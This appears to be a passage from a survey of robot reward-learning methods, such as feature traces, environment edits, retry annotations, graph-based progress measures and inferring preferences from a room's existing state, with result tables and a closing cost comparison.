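A person can demonstrate how a single feature changes instead of demonstrating the whole task. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, call a recording of this a feature trace. To teach a robot to keep a mug away from a laptop, the person holds the robot's hand above the laptop and moves it outward to a comfortable distance. The feature, closeness to the laptop, should fall at every step.

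Learnfun also looked for something that changed in one direction, but it relied on ordinary play to reveal the goal this way. Here the person moves the arm specifically to make the feature fall. A neural network learns the feature by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to every pair of moments in a trace. An average trace had 39 moments, which gives 741 pairs. Training also pushes the feature toward the same high value at the start of every trace and the same low value at the end. Corrections to the robot's motion then determine how much weight the new feature gets.

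The researchers compared learning from the traces with maximum-entropy learning from full demonstrations, using a neural network for the reward. Learning from the traces produced rewards closer to the true one at every amount of data they tried. They also planned movements between 100 pairs of start and end points under each reward, and the movements planned with the rewards learned from traces scored better on the true reward.

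Twelve volunteers then taught three features in a simulator, using ten traces for each. Their features were much more accurate than random ones, but all the volunteers had technical backgrounds and the researchers told them what to teach. A person correcting a robot in daily life may know that something is wrong without knowing how to demonstrate it.

Traces can contain by-products too, because moving the hand away from a laptop also changes the angles of the arm. When the network received both positions and rotations, accuracy fell considerably for two of the six features. The researchers tried choosing between positions and rotations automatically by training on half the traces and testing on the other half, which picked the right set about 85% of the time. Like varied demonstrations, traces that move away in different directions help because the distance to the laptop changes the same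 way in all of them, while the arm's posture doesn't.

### When the robot asks for help

The robot in this study asks for traces when its existing features can't explain a correction. It models the person as choosing corrections with probability proportional to

exp(β × total reward of the corrected movement)

A high β means that the person reliably chooses movements with more reward, while β = 0 means that the choices don't depend on the reward. If the estimated β is below a threshold, the robot concludes that it lacks a feature. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* and its longer version, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), use this rule.

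The rule saves people from teaching features that the robot already has, but a by-product can keep the robot from asking about a feature it lacks. Suppose the robot knows about distance from a cup but not about distance from a laptop, and the two objects are side by side. When someone pushes the arm away from the laptop, distance from the cup explains the push almost perfectly. The estimate of β stays high, so the robot learns to avoid the cup without asking about the missing feature.

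Another option is to train several models on the same data and ask about the situations where they disagree. Bobu and colleagues suggest choosing the starting points of traces this way, but left it for future work. In the earlier grid tasks, choosing informative comparisons had no clear benefit. Looking for disagreement also doesn't help if every model has learned to avoid the cup.

### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

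More corrections of the same kind can't separate the laptop from the cup. Suppose each centimeter of distance from the laptop is worth w₁ and each centimeter from the cup is worth w₂. A correction that takes the arm 30 cm farther from both shows only that

30w₁ + 30w₂ > 0

A person who cares only about the laptop and a person who cares only about the cup both satisfy this condition. Twenty similar corrections only repeat the condition, so they don't help distinguish between the two people.

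Now suppose the arm repeats its original path and the person slides the laptop 30 cm away. The improvement is 30w₁, so w₁ must be positive, and someone who cared only about the cup would have no reason to move the laptop. If the person then accepts the path with the cup still beside it, the cup probably doesn't matter. An intervention breaks the correlation because the person changes one variable without changing the other.

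Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) tested this in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, using a virtual robot and a laptop next to a harmless cup. When their models learned from corrections to the robot's motion, they all assigned high cost to the area where the two objects had been, and none learned that the laptop was the object to avoid. When the models learned from traces in which the laptop moved away, one learned a feature close to the true one.

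That model receives the position of the robot's hand relative to each object, so moving the laptop left has the same effect on its input as moving the hand right. The network from *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, which receives ordinary coordinates, couldn't connect the feature to the laptop even with the edits. Two models based on a graph of the objects penalized too wide an area. Useful information may therefore not help if the model represents the scene badly.

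So far, the case for edits is based more on logic than on experiments. Ngui and colleagues made all the traces themselves, measured only the error in the learned feature, and trained no policy. An edit can also be ambiguous. Moving the laptop away from the robot's path may also move it away from the cup, and the person may have wanted the two apart. Moving the laptop to a different spot beside the cup would test this.

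### Marking where a demonstrator starts over

Elapsed time needs a different remedy, because every uninterrupted success makes it look like progress. A failed grasp followed by another try is a useful exception. Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, ask annotators to mark only the moment when a correction begins. Their method, ReTVL, then trains a model to give that moment a lower value than moments shortly before and after it:

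value before the mistake > value at the retry < value after recovery

The model learns these comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula, giving less weight to moments farther from the mark. It still learns the usual time label t/T elsewhere in a successful recording.

The researchers trained the model on 30 recordings for each of four real-robot tasks and tested it on 20 others. The first row of the table shows what a frame counter would score. RECAP-Value was trained on the same tasks, using targets based on the remaining time.

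| Model | Order correlation on clean successes | Earlier moment scores above retry | Later moment scores above retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame counter | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Robometer | 0.994 | 0.086 | 0.828 |
| TOPReward | 0.903 | 0.329 | 0.917 |
| RECAP-Value | 0.985 | 0.296 | 0.854 |
| ReTVL | 0.987 | 0.740 | 0.967 |

Robometer's scores around retries are close to those of a frame counter. It may be tracking time, or it may be missing small mistakes. Part of ReTVL's advantage comes from training on the same kind of comparison that the test measures.

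The policy results are better evidence. The researchers trained policies to copy recordings of mixed quality, giving more weight to actions that raised the estimated value. Average success was 41% with equal weights, 63% with weights from RECAP-Value and 80% with weights from ReTVL, over 80 attempts each. ReTVL gave actions annotated as bad an average weight of 0.11, compared with 0.54 for RECAP-Value.

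The comparison format mattered too. When the researchers instead trained the model to predict a progress label that dips around each retry, the share of earlier moments it scored above the retry fell from 0.740 to 0.486.

ReTVL assumes that the situation gets worse before a retry and better after it. Qin and colleagues point out that some corrections fail and some retries are only exploration, and either would produce misleading comparisons. They used the values only to weight recorded actions, so no robot could search for behavior that the model overvalues.

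### Measuring the remaining distance

Comparing recordings can reveal setbacks without anyone marking them. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Actions Contribute Equally*, do this with PRIME, a method that makes each recorded moment a point in a graph and links successive moments. It also links moments from different recordings if the robot's position is nearly the same and the images look alike. The length of a link depends on how far the hand and gripper move, and progress is the reduction in the shortest distance to a successful ending.

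In a small example, one robot moves straight toward a hole, and its distance from the hole goes from 3 to 2 to 1 to 0 cm. A second robot drifts away before it recovers. The table shows the second robot's movement.

| Moment | Distance from hole | Time label | Remaining path, own recording only | Remaining path, both recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.17 | 7 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.33 | 6 | 2 |
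| 3 | 4 | 0.50 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.67 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.83 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Judged from its own recording alone, the drift from moment 2 to moment 3 looks like progress because it is part of the only known route to the hole. The other recording supplies a shorter route from moment 2, so the drift now counts as a loss of 2 cm. The remaining distance doesn't change while the robot stands still.

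The researchers used PRIME and other progress measures to choose which recorded actions a real robot should copy most often. These are the success rates with noisy demonstrations, from 30 attempts each.

| Task | Ordinary copying | Time labels | Best other progress model | PRIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer | 87% | 80% | 93% | 97% |
| Peg in hole | 33% | 17% | 53% | 73% |
| Harder peg in hole | 20% | 10% | 43% | 70% |
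| Charger | 10% | 0% | 33% | 50% |

Time labels did worse than ordinary copying in every task. PRIME also helped in simulated reinforcement learning, where a policy can seek out high rewards. The success rate was 67.4% with PRIME, 60.8% with time-based progress and 54.0% with a reward only for success. Results varied by about 6 points between runs, so PRIME's advantage over time-based progress is uncertain.

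PRIME depends on linking the right moments. In the harder peg task, a very strict rule for linking moments reduced success from 70% to 30%, probably because many setbacks again looked like progress. A very loose rule reduced it to 53% by creating shortcuts that the robot couldn't take. Linking moments by their images alone, without comparing the robot's position, reduced it to 27%.

Repeated scenes could cause similar trouble. A graph that linked the first and last presses in the earlier task of pressing a button eight times would show the task as nearly finished after one press. PRIME uses only the current observation, and Wang and colleagues leave versions with memory to future work.

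### Reading preferences from a room

A robot can learn something about a person's preferences even without a recording of that person. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) starts from the idea that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. An unbroken vase in the middle of a busy room suggests that someone has been walking around it.

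Their program considers possible rewards and asks how likely each would have been to lead to the current state:

P(current state | reward) = sum of P(past | reward) over all pasts that end in this state

Suppose a person who didn't care about the vase would have left it intact half the time, and one who did care would have done so 98% of the time. Finding the vase intact then roughly doubles the odds that the person cares about it. If the vase stands in a corner that nobody passes, both people would leave it intact, so the robot learns nothing about whether the person cares.

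The researchers tested this in small grid worlds, giving the program a model of how the world works and a list of features. In one room, a toy train ran around a track by itself. The program put no weight on the train's location, since the train would have moved whatever the person wanted. It would ignore a clock for the same reason. A simpler rule that penalized every change from the current state made the robot break the train immediately to keep it in place.

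Some of the inferred rewards still included by-products. In one test, a battery was missing and the train was running, and the program inferred that the person wanted both a running train and fewer batteries. The two explanations were almost indistinguishable, because keeping the train running uses up batteries. The robot still behaved correctly in that test. It failed when a vase stood far from the person's usual route but in the robot's path, and the robot walked straight through it. The rule against all changes would have prevented this.

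*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to simulated robots, where listing every possible past is impractical. The extended method trains models to work backward from the observed state to plausible earlier ones. It then raises the reward for features of these reconstructed pasts and lowers it for features of what the current policy would do from the same starting points. It learned fairly good policies from a few states, and in some cases reproduced a skill, such as balancing on one leg, from a single state. Each state included joint speeds, so it contained more information about the motion than a photograph would.

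Lindner and colleagues note that a messy room may belong to someone who is too busy to clean it. The method can wrongly infer that this person prefers the mess, because it relies on the assumption that people were able to get what they wanted.

### Costs, errors and tests

The remedies require different kinds of help, and researchers have tested some of them much harder than others.

| Information | Who supplies it, and the cost | What an error can do | Main test |
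|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | User and language model; a phrase for each preference | Penalize the real goal | Predictions and choices among recordings |
| Markers and speech | Demonstrator; under 15 seconds to attach markers | Hide an object that matters | Policies trained by imitation |
| Feature traces | Person guiding the arm; about ten traces per feature | Teach a correlated feature, such as posture | Feature and reward error; planned movements |
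| Environment edits | Person rearranging the scene | Credit the wrong object or relation | Feature error |
| Retry marks | Annotator; one mark per retry | Lower the value of useful actions | Policies trained by weighted copying |
| Graph distance | Program, given which recordings succeeded | Create false shortcuts or miss setbacks | Weighted copying; simulated reinforcement learning |
| Existing state | No extra human work, but a model of the environment | Treat neglect or bad luck as a preference | Planning in grids; policies for simulated robots |

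Only the work on graph distance and the later work on existing states trained policies by reinforcement learning on the inferred reward, the test that exposed the spinning arm and the misplaced spoon. Instructions, feature traces and environment edits may also pass this test, but the evidence for them so far comes from predictions, planned movements and choices among recordings.

The remedies also address different by-products. Retry marks and graph distance can show that later states aren't always better, but they can't show whether a robot should pick up the large cube or the red one if the large cube is red in every recording. An instruction, a marker or a change to the scene can show that, but won't necessarily help a progress model detect a dropped cup. A robot that faces both problems may therefore need both kinds of information.
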